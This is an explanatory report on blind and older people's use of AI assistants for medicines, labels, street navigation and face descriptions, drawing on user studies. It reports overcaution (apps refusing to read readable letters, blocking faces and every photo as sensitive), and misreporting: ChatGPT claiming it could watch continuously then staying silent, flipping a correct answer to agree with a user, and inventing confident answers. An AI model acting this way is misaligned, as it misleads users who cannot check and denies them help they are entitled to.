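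Most older Americans who use AI for health seem to have a doctor they can reach. In KFF's first poll, only 6% of users over 50 said a major reason for asking AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 38% of those under 30. An older person whose speaker refers them to a doctor during office hours may therefore only need to make a phone call. Reaching a doctor is harder at night, and *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (The Star, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which about four in ten respondents had turned to AI because they wanted help outside normal business hours.

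The harm a cautious answer can do also depends on the form it takes. Suppose a woman who has taken prednisone for several months asks at eleven at night whether she can stop, because it keeps her awake. Stopping suddenly can be dangerous, since her body may no longer make enough cortisol, a hormone it needs. If the speaker refuses to discuss medicines, she has to decide alone. It could instead say, "Don't stop it suddenly, because that can make you seriously ill. Ask your pharmacist in the morning about taking it earlier in the day." That answer protects her and doesn't depend on her dose. If she asks only what prednisone is for, the speaker can simply tell her.

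When someone describes symptoms, false reassurance may be more dangerous than saying too little. AARP cites an evaluation in *Nature Medicine* in which ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies tested. It advised some patients with life-threatening conditions to stay at home or book an appointment. The result covers only one product, as tested by early 2026. A person who lives alone has nobody at home to overrule such advice. If a user mentions chest pain or trouble breathing, a speaker should tell them to get emergency help before it discusses possible causes.

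A home speaker should also be able to call for help. Two participants in Pradhan and colleagues' study wanted to use Alexa to reach emergency services or particular people, but neither could find out how.

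## Blind people who have AI read labels and describe objects

A home speaker relies on its user to say which pills are in the cupboard, but a phone can use a photo of the bottle. Many blind people use apps such as Microsoft's Seeing AI and Be My Eyes, which includes Be My AI, to read their post, tell tins apart and find out whether food has gone off. They take a photo, the app describes it, and the phone's screen reader speaks the description. Newer versions use language models that accept images, so the user can also ask questions about the photo.

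The answer stays on the phone, so a user who misheard a number can have a screen reader repeat it word by word. Repeating it doesn't help if the app misread the label, because the user can't look at the label to compare.

### Two weeks with a camera app

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, asked 20 blind and low-vision people to keep a two-week diary of how they used an app called VisionPal. The researchers built the app, modelled on Seeing AI, because the commercial apps don't let outsiders collect data. It ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants were aged 19 to 75, had all used similar apps before, and took part between October and December 2024. They produced 551 diary entries, each with a photo, the app's description and any conversation that followed.

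The app began with a one-sentence description, which was nearly always accurate. The researchers scored each description 3 if everything in it matched the photo, 2 if one detail was false, and 1 if more than one was false. The average was 2.9, and 92% of descriptions scored 3.

The app did much worse when participants asked it questions. They asked 626, but the researchers set aside 77 that nobody could have answered from the photo, for example because it was too blurred. Of the other 549, the app answered 311 (56.6%) correctly and another 35 correctly but incompletely. It gave false information in response to 122 (22.2%) and declined to answer 59 (10.8%). In the remaining 22 cases, it ignored the question or the connection failed. Of the 468 answers it gave, 26% contained false information.

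Participants asked the app to read text or graphics more often than anything else, and its replies to these requests were among the least reliable. Of the 156 replies, 54 (34.6%) contained an error. The app declined 28 of the questions and gave no usable reply to ten more, so 46% of the 118 answers it did give were at least partly wrong. It got cooking times and addresses wrong, and it confused medicine doses such as 100 mg and 200 mg. It was much better at describing colours and other visual features, and 77% of those answers were fully correct.

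The gap between descriptions and answers is partly due to the difference between the two tasks. A model can leave out the small print when it describes a photo in one sentence, but it has to read the small print to answer a question about the dose. The researchers also kept the first description short to encourage questions, and participants probably asked mostly about what it had left out.

Newer models have since replaced that version of GPT-4o, so these error rates don't measure how often today's apps are wrong. But the tendency to answer without evidence has persisted, as the Vaseline question in the wound-care experiment showed.

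### Why a wrong dose sounds right

Older text-recognition software often made mistakes that blind users could correct without seeing the page, because the misread words made no sense. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people in the autumn of 2023, most of whom relied on such software. Participants had learned to hear "dot corn" as "dot com", and one worked out that "Heetos" must be Cheetos.

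If an AI confuses 100 mg with 200 mg, the listener can't detect the error from the sentence alone, because both doses are plausible and many medicines come in both strengths. The rest of the answer may be right, including the name of the drug and the instruction to take it with food, which gives the listener good reason to believe the dose too. Older software can also make plausible mistakes that are hard to notice. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees heard that a form was due on October 1, when "10/01" on the page meant January 10.

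VisionPal's users trusted it fairly well. After each use they could rate their trust in the information, and the average was 3.76 out of 5, just short of the point labelled "trustworthy". Only 26 of the 446 completed surveys had a rating of 1 or 2. According to Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, these low ratings typically came from people who had immediately found out that the answer was wrong, by acting on it or by asking someone sighted. One man asked whether his cheese had any blue mould. The app told him none was visible, but a friend nearby could see it.

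If the friend had not been there, he might well have given that answer a 4. The ratings reflect how trustworthy an answer seemed when the user heard it, so undiscovered errors don't lower them. Most of the participants had no way to know which answers deserved a low rating, so their high ratings don't show that they were careless.

People may also blame themselves for errors they do find. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people who used chatbots and Be My AI. When a description was wrong, all of them first suspected a problem with the photo, such as the lighting, the angle or a blurred lens. The researchers had supplied a sample photo of a man with a white cane in one hand and a dog's lead in the other, and Be My AI described each in the wrong hand. One participant wondered whether the upload had flipped the picture, which it hadn't.

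Bad photos do cause errors, so retaking one is sensible. But a user who blames the camera for every error has no reason to trust the model less next time. Some users also trust the model for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Adnin and Das found that even people sceptical of chatbots tended to trust Be My AI, partly because its descriptions were so detailed and partly because it spared them from asking a sighted person.

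### When the app declines, and when it should

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call VisionPal's 59 non-answers abstentions, but many were closer to refusals. The app declined 28 questions about text, mostly because of how it handled private information such as names and addresses. It handled this information inconsistently, refusing to read one participant's envelope but reading another participant a whole letter with details of his salary. It also declined some questions about people in photos.

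The app refused to read some text that it could read, but when text was unreadable, it made up a confident-sounding answer. Someone who relies on the app to read a label needs it to read what it can and to say when it can't. The refusals also did little to protect privacy, because a blind person whose phone won't read a letter about their salary may have to show the letter to a neighbour.

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models decline to answer when they should. The researchers, from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University, first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, 87% of whom used AI as a visual aid or would consider it. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to verify what the AI told them.

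The researchers then tested 12 freely available models according to their paper, or 13 according to Hildebrandt (2026), *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, a news article about the study. Only the seven that could handle video took the abstention test, which had 882 questions about 98 videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed of things around them. Some questions were about what an object looked like, some were about where it was, and some were about things the video did not show. For the last kind, the right answer was that there wasn't enough information. When asked what was written on a parcel, for example, one model answered "Amazon", although it could not have known that from the video.

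A separate language model graded each answer from 1 to 3, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. The scores are so not exact percentages of correct answers, but a model that never reported lacking information would score close to zero in the last column.

| Model | What it looks like | Where it is | Not shown in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 78.2 | 63.4 | 7.7 |
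| VideoChat-Flash | 72.4 | 64.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.9 | 58.5 | 12.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2.5 | 67.7 | 59.4 | 9.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.4 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0 | 49.7 | 13.4 |

LLaVA-Video was the best at describing what objects looked like but the worst at identifying questions it couldn't answer, so a designer who chose a model only for its descriptions would have picked the one most likely to make something up.

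Telling the models to admit uncertainty helped only a little. Some improved slightly on the unanswerable questions, but others began to decline questions they could have answered. Such an instruction can make a model decline more often without making it better at recognizing which questions it can't answer. A blind user would then lose some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that the hardest questions get the most confident answers. The paper doesn't quite establish that, because it measured whether the models answered, not how confident they sounded. The models were also fairly small, dated from 2025 or earlier, and were chosen partly because they needed little computing power. Their scores are a poor guide to larger commercial models, but they show that a test of ordinary questions can miss this weakness entirely.

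Saying "Don't know" can work well in a camera app that has a usable measure of its own confidence. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), 12 blind and low-vision people used an app at home to identify 15 groceries, twice. The app was an older kind of recogniser, not a language model, and had been trained on those items. It spoke the product's name, or "Don't know" if its confidence fell below a set level.

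The app said "Don't know" 216 times, and more than half the time the participant turned the object round and tried again. On the trials where this happened, the app said it about twice before naming the object. Taking another photo or two is easy at a kitchen table, but a pedestrian at a kerb may not have time. Because retaking a photo is usually so easy, a camera app can require more confidence before it answers than a home speaker that has nothing else to go on. It should also say what was wrong with the photo instead of just "Don't know".

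### Four ways to check, and what they cost

Even with these abstentions, about a quarter of the names Hong and Kacorri's app gave were wrong, so its users still had to catch errors. Blind people interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues described four ways to do this. The question for each is whether it would have caught the wrong dose.

Many interviewees tested an app on things they already knew. One pointed Be My AI at the shelves of a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Another advised beginners not to test an app on anything that could hurt them if the app was wrong. Testing mainly requires time, spread over weeks of use, and it teaches users how reliable the app is in general. Someone who has learned that the app muddles numbers will be wary of any dose it reads out, but still won't know whether a particular dose is right. What users have learned can also go out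 of date when the app is updated.

Touch, hearing and smell are quicker ways to check. One interviewee could tell a can of beans from a can of corn by shaking it. When another app suggested that a packet was an ice pop or ice cream bar, the user knew from the feel of the wrapping that it was corn on the cob. These checks take a few seconds and bother nobody, but they depend on having handled the item before. They also can't reveal what is printed on a label, and two bottles of the same medicine in different strengths may feel alike.

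In Hong and Kacorri's experiment, blind participants held groceries and were asked to spot the AI's mistakes in identifying them. They could tell chicken broth from diced tomatoes by how the contents moved, but not Coca-Cola from Diet Coke, which come in the same kind of can. On average they caught 49% of the errors, with large differences between people. Nowrin and Vertanen's listeners did no better at catching speech recognition errors.

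Participants did not get better at catching errors with practice, at least over two rounds. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, which was not a significant difference. They were certain or very certain of their judgement in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong name, and eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. Outside the experiment they might catch fewer errors, because they would not be looking for them. When Hong and Kacorri asked participants about the apps they already used, one said, "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," and in nine of 20 cases participants said they never verified the output.

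Some people check an app's answer with a second app or an old-fashioned scanner. This takes minutes and may not settle the question. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees photographed a room, heard about a clock from one app and a hat from another, and was unsure whether it was either. Another wanted to check the order of the buttons on a grill, but the second app could read only text and the buttons had symbols. Checking a dose with a second app is a good idea, since the user would at least know something was wrong if the numbers differed. Matching numbers are less reassuring than they seem. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that Seeing AI and Be My AI both use models of the same GPT family, so they may well make the same mistake.

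The user can ask a sighted person to read the label. Interviewees asked partners, parents, colleagues and the driver who came to pick them up. This is the only one of the four methods that would reliably catch the wrong dose, but it is also the most burdensome. Somebody has to be available, and the user has to let them see the label. Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers, and Aira with trained agents, but the volunteers are strangers and Aira charges for its service. The user also gives up some of the independence that made the app attractive.

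Some cases allow cleverer checks. A school employee asked Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, then dialled it to see whether that phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor, so the number was wrong. This was a safe test because a wrong call does no harm, but taking a dose of medicine would not be a safe way to check whether the AI had read it correctly.

Users can also question the app. One of Adnin and Das's participants doubted that the dog in the sample photo was a Rottweiler and asked Be My AI whether it was sure. It replied confidently. He then told it to prove that the animal was a guide dog, and it said it had assumed this because of the white cane. The second prompt was more useful because it asked for the basis of the answer. Questioning the app won't always work, though. In Alharbi and colleagues' study, Be My AI misidentified an interviewee's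 white cane as a hiking pole and didn't change its answer when the user asked whether it might be a white cane.

Checking is a lot of work, so people reserve it for important matters. Adnin and Das found that their participants would not rely entirely on AI for decisions about money or medicines, but worried less about errors in personal matters. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) found much the same among 19 blind and low-vision Americans, who used AI for small everyday requests and went back to a person when the stakes were high.

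This is a reasonable way to use an unreliable tool, and it makes people more likely to check a wrong dose than a wrong shirt colour. But Dey and colleagues point out that the user has to know in advance which questions are serious. Someone with a nut allergy may not think of asking a yoghurt's flavour as a medical question. Dey and colleagues also found that errors were easiest to catch when the user already knew something about the subject, but people often use the app because they don't have that knowledge. The habit of checking can also fade. One of VisionPal's users gradually stopped cross-checking after getting many correct answers.

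Blind people can check a good deal of what an AI tells them, but the methods they can use alone work best on shapes, textures and familiar things, and worst on small print.

### Letting the user hear where models disagree

An app could do some of the comparing itself. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a system that has GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each describe the same image three times. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine descriptions into single facts and merges them into one text that keeps the differences, such as a table top that is "marble or glass or wood". It also writes a short summary of where the descriptions agree, where they disagree and what only some of them mention.

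Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried it on nine images, including a medicine container, a map and an outfit. They got a single description for three of the images, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged text and summary for the last three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything that seemed unreliable, and then rated the description's reliability from 1 to 7.

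| What participants received | Average reliability rating | Claims rightly flagged | Claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 5.78 | 18 | 5 |
| List of nine descriptions | 4.76 | 69 | 17 |
| Merged text and summary | 3.93 | 91 | 13 |

The correctly flagged claims were either false or impossible to confirm from the image. The table leaves out claims that participants flagged as opinion.

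Participants trusted the descriptions much less once they could hear the disagreements. Lower trust is only an improvement if people doubt the right claims, and the flags suggest that participants usually did. With the merged text and summary, they correctly flagged five times as many claims as with a single description, while their false alarms rose from 5 to 13. The share of their flags that were correct rose from 78% to 88%.

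That comparison somewhat overstates the system's benefit. Nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so participants had more errors to find. Chen and colleagues don't report how many errors each version contained, so we know that participants found more errors, but not whether they found a larger share of them.

The researchers also picked all nine images because they were likely to make models disagree. Some were badly framed or blurred, some were charts and maps, and some called for a judgment of taste. For images like these, a trust rating of 5.78 out of 7 was probably too high. But people who use these apps also take plenty of photos that any model can describe correctly, and the experiment didn't include any. If small differences in wording made people distrust those descriptions too, they would waste time checking good answers or stop using the app. One participant flagged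 a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. A fairer test would mix easy and hard images to see whether trust fell only for the hard ones.

Agreement between models can also mislead. If all three misread the dose on a label in the same way, the summary will list the wrong dose as a point of agreement. One participant said the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure". An accurate read-back before bad advice poses a similar danger.

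Even so, disagreement between descriptions was a much better clue than those participants used when they had only one description. In that case, they mostly objected to missing details, and sometimes to words such as "appears to be". One participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it was among the worst for factual errors. When participants had several descriptions, almost all of their flags came from noticing a conflict between two descriptions.

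Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred the variations to a single description. But they did not want to listen to all nine, and 13 said the plain list was too much to process, especially with a screen reader. Eleven liked the summary best. For a question about a medicine, the summary could be one sentence: "Two of the three models read 200 milligrams, and one read 100."

### What to say about a pill bottle

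Suppose a blind woman with epilepsy has two identical bottles of lamotrigine, one with 100 mg tablets and one with 200 mg. She lives alone and it is late, so she asks an app which bottle she is holding. If the app is wrong, she could take half her usual dose and have seizures again, or take twice as much as usual and become dizzy.

Pill bottles are hard to photograph. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Seeing AI and a rival, OrCam, read every word in printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Language models have improved on that software, but the label still curves out of view. The app's best reply may therefore include an instruction, such as "It's lamotrigine, but I can't see the whole number. Turn the bottle slowly to the right." This reply avoids guessing the number and tells the user how to get it.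 Several of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees wanted this sort of guidance, and complained that existing apps announced which edge of a page was in view without saying which way to move.

If the app can read the number but isn't certain, it should say so and give the reason. Blind users don't all want this in the same form. Some of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees liked a percentage because, if it was low, they would know to find a sighted reader. One preferred words such as "possible", attached to the exact part of the document the app was unsure about. Another didn't want to know, since the app either worked or it didn't. One objected that a percentage would be worthless because the app can't compare its reading with the original.

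That last objection is strong against a confidence score given alone, because a model that scores its own certainty can be wrong about that too. It is weaker against a reason the user can act on, such as "There's glare on the first digit", or a report that two readings of the same label differed.

When a second or third photo doesn't settle the matter, the app should offer to connect her to a person. Be My AI can do this easily because the same app can call a sighted volunteer. The app should let her decide whether to make the call, since she might not want a stranger to see her name and her medicine.

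An app that refused to read medicine labels at all would be hard to defend. If a blind user would otherwise guess between two bottles, she would be wrong half the time, and an app that read the dose correctly nine times out of ten would be much safer even if she never caught an error. The case for refusal is stronger if she would otherwise ring a neighbour who could read the label for her. But the app has no way to detect which she would do, and it can suggest ringing the neighbour and still read the label.

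When a user asks whether cheese is mouldy, an app should need much better evidence to say "no" than to say "yes". A user who throws the cheese away loses very little, but a photo that shows no mould may have missed it on the other side. The same applies to a question about nuts when the photo cuts off the list of ingredients. The app should therefore say which part of the object the photo shows. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest a similar reply for fruit, in which the app says it is moderately confident that the fruit is ripe and tells the user to check its softness and smell before eating it. For the cheese, the app could say, "I can't see any mould on this side. Turn it over and take another photo, and smell it before you eat it."

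## Blind pedestrians guided by a live voice assistant

A street keeps changing, so a blind pedestrian needs descriptions that keep up. Live video should help, because the user can point a phone or camera glasses ahead and talk to the assistant about whatever comes into view. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight people, six blind and two with low vision.

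### Two hours with ChatGPT's camera

Each participant spent two hours at the University of Michigan with ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. Four of the nine tasks involved objects, such as sorting spray bottles by scent. The other five required participants to find or describe things around them, including an umbrella in a room, the lift or stairs on a floor, and a sheltered bench outdoors. None of the tasks involved crossing a road. Two researchers walked with each participant and stepped in when necessary for safety.

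ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. It correctly told one man which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When glare hid a label, it asked the user to tilt the bar away from the light, and then it read the label aloud. It also helped a woman with some sight in one eye find an entrance. She couldn't make out the glass doors it described, so she asked for another landmark, and it told her to head for a bright area. She walked towards it, listening for people coming in, and reached the door.

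The assistant's directions were mostly wrong or vague, and all eight participants complained about them. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her when there wasn't. It told another that the lift was behind a wooden door, and when she asked how it knew, it said it had assumed this from the usual layout of buildings. It also failed to keep track of where people had been, and told one participant to turn round and go back when she had already turned round.

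Chang and colleagues did not count the errors, so their study shows how the tool failed but not how often. The study is also nearly two years old. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that OpenAI will retire Advanced voice on December 11, 2026, but will keep it running for live video until its replacement, GPT-Live, can handle video. Blind people who want live video from ChatGPT therefore still depend on the feature that Chang and colleagues studied, though OpenAI may have improved the model behind it.

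### Silence that sounds like "all clear"

All the participants tried to get ChatGPT to describe things continuously, and none succeeded. One man said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked it to tell him when it could read the main label. It said it would, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. Another man said he doubted that it would describe anything new unless he asked. It replied that it could see the camera feed in real time and that there was "no need to ask specific questions". It described the room once, but when he moved the camera again he heard nothing. "See? It's lying to me," he said. A third participant had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times.

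In the spice bottle case, the assistant's silence wasted a few seconds. But a pedestrian who says "Tell me if a car comes" and hears "Sure" will take silence to mean that no car is coming. An assistant that can't keep watch should decline the request, because promising a warning and then not giving it is more dangerous than not promising one.

### Why asking again doesn't help

One woman held two spray bottles, both scented with ruby grapefruit, and ChatGPT identified them correctly. She asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus. It replied that the scent was peppermint citrus if the label said so. She asked what the label did say, and it told her the scent was "definitely peppermint citrus". When she asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, it apologised for its mistake and thanked her for catching it.

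She had done what a careful user should do, and she ended up with a worse answer than she started with. Asking again is a useful check only if the reply depends on what the camera shows. If an assistant agrees with every suggestion, it says "yes" whether or not the suggestion is true, so its "yes" should not make the user any surer. In practice it probably will, because it sounds like a second opinion.

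The same habit can produce correct answers, which makes it harder to notice. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind man who photographed a dog bed in a supermarket and heard from Be My AI that it cost $699.90. When he asked whether the price was $69.99, the app corrected itself. The researchers could not tell whether it had rechecked the photo or just agreed with him.

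An open question such as "What does the label say?" is safer than one that contains a guess. But the woman with the spray bottles asked that and still got a wrong answer, perhaps because she had already mentioned peppermint. Starting a new conversation might have helped. Asking opposite questions, such as "Is the road clear?" and "Is a car coming?", might also help, since an assistant that says yes to both can't be relied on for either. On a busy road, though, the traffic may change before the second answer.

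ChatGPT's cheerful tone added to the problem. The assistant told people they were "almost there" while sending them the wrong way. One participant pointed out that someone might hear this just as they were about to step off an edge.

### "Are you able to read them off the label?"

A woman who had been blind since birth asked ChatGPT for the ingredients on two seasoning bottles, but the sides facing the camera didn't list them. ChatGPT told her what such seasonings usually contain and suggested she check the label. When she asked it to check the label for her, it repeated the usual ingredients and then asked whether she could read them herself. It asked other participants similar questions about signs and doors. Several told ChatGPT that they were blind, but most of the time it went on giving advice that only a sighted person could use.

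Telling sighted users to "check the label" is reasonable, because they learn that the answer may be wrong and where to find the right one. A blind user asks because she can't read the label, so the same advice doesn't help her. ChatGPT should have asked her to turn the bottles, as a camera app should when only part of a pill label is in view.

The assistant also told a participant looking for the stairs or an entrance that she might have to check a sign or ask someone nearby. A passer-by could at least answer the question, but she would first have to find one without seeing, and she may have turned to the assistant to avoid asking. She said that a blind person might feel dismissed by this advice, and that nobody really wants others to know they cannot see. To refer her properly, the assistant would have to help her reach someone who can answer.

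### What pedestrians want from the assistant

Some blind people are already wary of using AI assistants to get around. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied 11 blind adults who used Be My AI in a laboratory session and then for ten days in their daily lives, sending it photos rather than live video. Participants generally trusted it less for locating things than for other tasks, especially when they were in a hurry. One participant did not trust it for "moving from one area to another", and another preferred human help when traffic cones blocked her path. A third participant said she would not feel comfortable using it on the street because it would take her attention away from her surroundings.

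She was the only participant reported as ruling out using the app in the street, and another trusted it to read road signs and to tell whether the pavement was clear. About four-fifths of the diary interactions took place indoors, so the study provides little evidence about roads. Her objection is still important because it would apply even if the app were perfectly accurate. Blind pedestrians listen to traffic to decide when to cross, and the app's voice can cover the sound of a car.

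The cane also affects what people ask. In corridors, Chang and colleagues' participants seldom asked about obstacles that a cane would find, and asked about lifts and signs instead. In a room, where they often felt their way along walls and tables, they sometimes asked whether anything was in the way. One man said that such tools could supplement mobility skills but would never replace them. Erin Lauridsen of LightHouse for the Blind in San Francisco made much the same point in a Microsoft blog post about Soundscape, an app that marks places with sounds. She said that dogs, canes and blindness skills take care of obstacles, and that "the gap is knowing where things are".

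### What the companies tell blind users about roads

The most explicit warning is in Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026), which tells users "Do not use Be My Eyes to cross the street" because there are too many variables for either volunteers or AI to do this safely. It also says the services are not a mobility aid and do not replace a cane, a dog or a human guide. Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024) doesn't mention roads, but tells people not to use the app where they could be harmed, or as their main way of learning about their surroundings.

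When Chang and colleagues' participants opened the video mode, OpenAI also displayed a warning not to use it for live navigation or for decisions that could affect their safety. The warning disappeared quickly, and screen readers could not read it out. In *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page current in December 2026, OpenAI advises users to check important answers, especially those that depend on location. It tells drivers to set up the app before they set off, but the page has no advice for blind pedestrians.

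A warning in the terms of service does little for a blind pedestrian at a kerb. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diary study, about a tenth of the interactions included questions about where things were or which way to go, although Be My Eyes had already ruled out use as a mobility aid. Many of these questions were probably harmless, such as where the ranch dressing was in the fridge. But if a company doesn't want people to rely on its assistant to cross the street, the assistant should say so aloud when they ask about crossing.

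Research on road crossings is at an early stage. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes an attempt to use GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, to assess the risk of crossing for blind pedestrians. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) proposes grading models' descriptions by blind and low-vision people's preferences, including whether a description is sufficient and how afraid it makes them. That could help designers choose better wording, but people may prefer a description that omits a cyclist. Neither paper shows how often a current model, or a pair of smart glasses, would wrongly report that a road was clear.

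### Three replies at the kerb

Suppose a blind man with a cane reaches an unfamiliar crossing that has no beeping walk signal. He holds up his phone and asks, "Can I cross now?"

The assistant could answer and state its uncertainty, as in "I think it's clear, but I'm not certain." This is more honest, but it works badly for a blind pedestrian at the roadside, who must still either cross or wait. A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 metres in three seconds, so the answer may be out of date by the time the pedestrian has heard it. The camera also faces only one way at a time, and a car may be coming from the other direction. Even if the assistant were right 99 times in 100 when it reported a clear road, someone who crossed ten roads a day would get a wrong "clear" about once every ten days.

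Most of those errors would not end in a collision, because he would also be listening and drivers can brake. His training does protect him, but the assistant's voice interferes with it by making traffic harder to hear. The cane protects him less, because it finds the kerb and the post but can't detect an approaching car. One of Chang and colleagues' participants said he would rather have no information than misleading information, which is a sound preference at a kerb.

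A more conservative assistant would answer only about fixed things, such as the street name or a post with a button. Those answers stay true while it is speaking, and reading signs is close to what ChatGPT did best in the study. The pedestrian could also feel for the post with his cane or hand, and if it isn't there, he would discover the error before stepping into the road.

The assistant still needs to be careful when describing some fixed features. ChatGPT was poor at directions, so "there's a button on a post near you" is safer than "two metres to your left". The assistant should mention traffic lights only if it can see them in the picture. If it guesses from typical street layouts, it might report lights that don't exist, and a blind pedestrian would then expect cars to stop. A lit "walk" sign can change within seconds, so the assistant should treat it as traffic rather than as a fixed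 sign.

The third policy is to refuse questions about crossing and call a human. Volunteers can help people find their way. Mike Buckley of Be My Eyes told Hadley, an organisation that helps people with vision loss, that he once guided a lost man through a town in India by reading the street signs the man showed him. Callers can also keep a hand free for the cane, since Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses* says the service is available on all of its AI glasses. Chang and colleagues note that trained human guides describe things without being asked and sound less confident in unfamiliar places. ChatGPT's trouble doing these two things was among its main weaknesses. Volunteers don't have the training those guides have, and Be My Eyes does not guarantee the quality of their help.

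A human on a video call can't take over the crossing itself, though. Be My Eyes' ban covers its volunteers as well as its AI. Guide Dogs NSW/ACT, an Australian charity, provides specialists in orientation and mobility, the skills blind people learn for getting around safely. According to its *Be My Eyes Safety Guidelines* (2026), even these specialists, who describe what the camera shows, don't talk to users who are crossing a road, using stairs or boarding a bus, because talking could distract them. They also leave every decision to the user, since they can't see all of the user's surroundings. If they can't help enough over video, they try to help the user find someone nearby who can.

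The best reply combines the second and third policies. The assistant should read the signs but refuse to judge whether the road is clear, however confident it is. It might say, "The sign says Mill Street, and I can see a post with a button. I can't judge traffic. Shall I call a volunteer to help you get your bearings?" It should then stay quiet until the pedestrian has crossed.

The refusal does this man little harm, because he can still cross as he did before he had the app. That makes it easier to defend than a refusal to read a pill bottle, which might leave the user guessing between two doses, although Be My Eyes forbids both uses in the same terms. Someone who has recently lost their sight and had no mobility training is much worse off without the app's help. They would gain more from help at the kerb, but they would also be less able to notice when the assistant wrongly said "it's clear".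 If they tell the assistant they don't know how to cross safely, it should help them find someone nearby to walk across with them, and offer to look up mobility training once they are home.

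## The refusal to describe faces to blind users

In 2023, Be My AI withheld descriptions of faces from blind users who wanted them, mainly to protect the people in the photos. A refusal to judge traffic, by contrast, protects the pedestrian who asked.

### From blurred faces to blocked photos

Be My Eyes piloted the app, which ran on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it from March to early August 2023, and by September the test group had grown to 16,000. One tester was Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who ran an employment agency in New Zealand. According to *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a July 2023 New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, the app stopped telling him about faces and said it had obscured them for privacy. Mosen felt he should have the same information as a sighted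 person.

During a speech that month, Buckley, the head of Be My Eyes, photographed the president of the National Federation of the Blind on stage. The app described a man in a suit and tie near a podium, but the system had blurred his face. Buckley asked how blind people were supposed to use such a tool on social media, or to look at their grandchildren on a holiday card. The speech was later printed in *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (Buckley, 2024).

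The reports from September were more confusing. In the comments on AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page on a site for blind users of Apple products, a tester reported on September 8 that the app could describe faces again. Three days later, another tester tried a family portrait of his nephew smiling and holding a dog. The app had described it well before, but now he got a message that the image was blocked because it might contain "sensitive content". He then got the same message for every photo he shared, including one of a birthday card from his grandmother.

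On September 18 Be My Eyes responded in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It attributed the blurring to OpenAI's system and called the result "frustrating and disappointing". It said that without descriptions of faces, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance and enjoying family photos and social media. David Redmond of the charity Vision Ireland said the descriptions came back the next morning. When he asked the chief executive what had happened, he learned only that the feature was working.

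The protests may have changed the rule, but nobody involved confirmed it. A week later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) that it was still designing ways for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone.

### What OpenAI was worried about

OpenAI trained the model to refuse three kinds of question about people. The first kind was about a person's identity. Illinois and European countries require companies to get people's consent before using biometric data such as faceprints, and a tool that named strangers could break those laws. The model could also invent a name. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said it might mistake one famous technology executive for another. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people.

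The model also refused most questions about sensitive traits such as age and race. OpenAI was concerned about bias and noted that harm could occur even if the model was equally accurate for every group. Finally, the model refused to guess things a photo can't show, such as a woman's job or which of two people was more dangerous.

None of this explains why a blind man shouldn't hear that his nephew is smiling. Be My Eyes said in its statement that it wanted basic descriptions and was not asking for identification, but blurring faces prevented both.

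There was a practical case for the blunter method of hiding faces, though. Redmond reported that the app had once given him a person's name unprompted, and had called someone's hair messy. If a model can't reliably describe a face without naming its owner, hiding the face is a safer way to protect that person than telling the model not to name them, but it is also the method that most disadvantages blind users.

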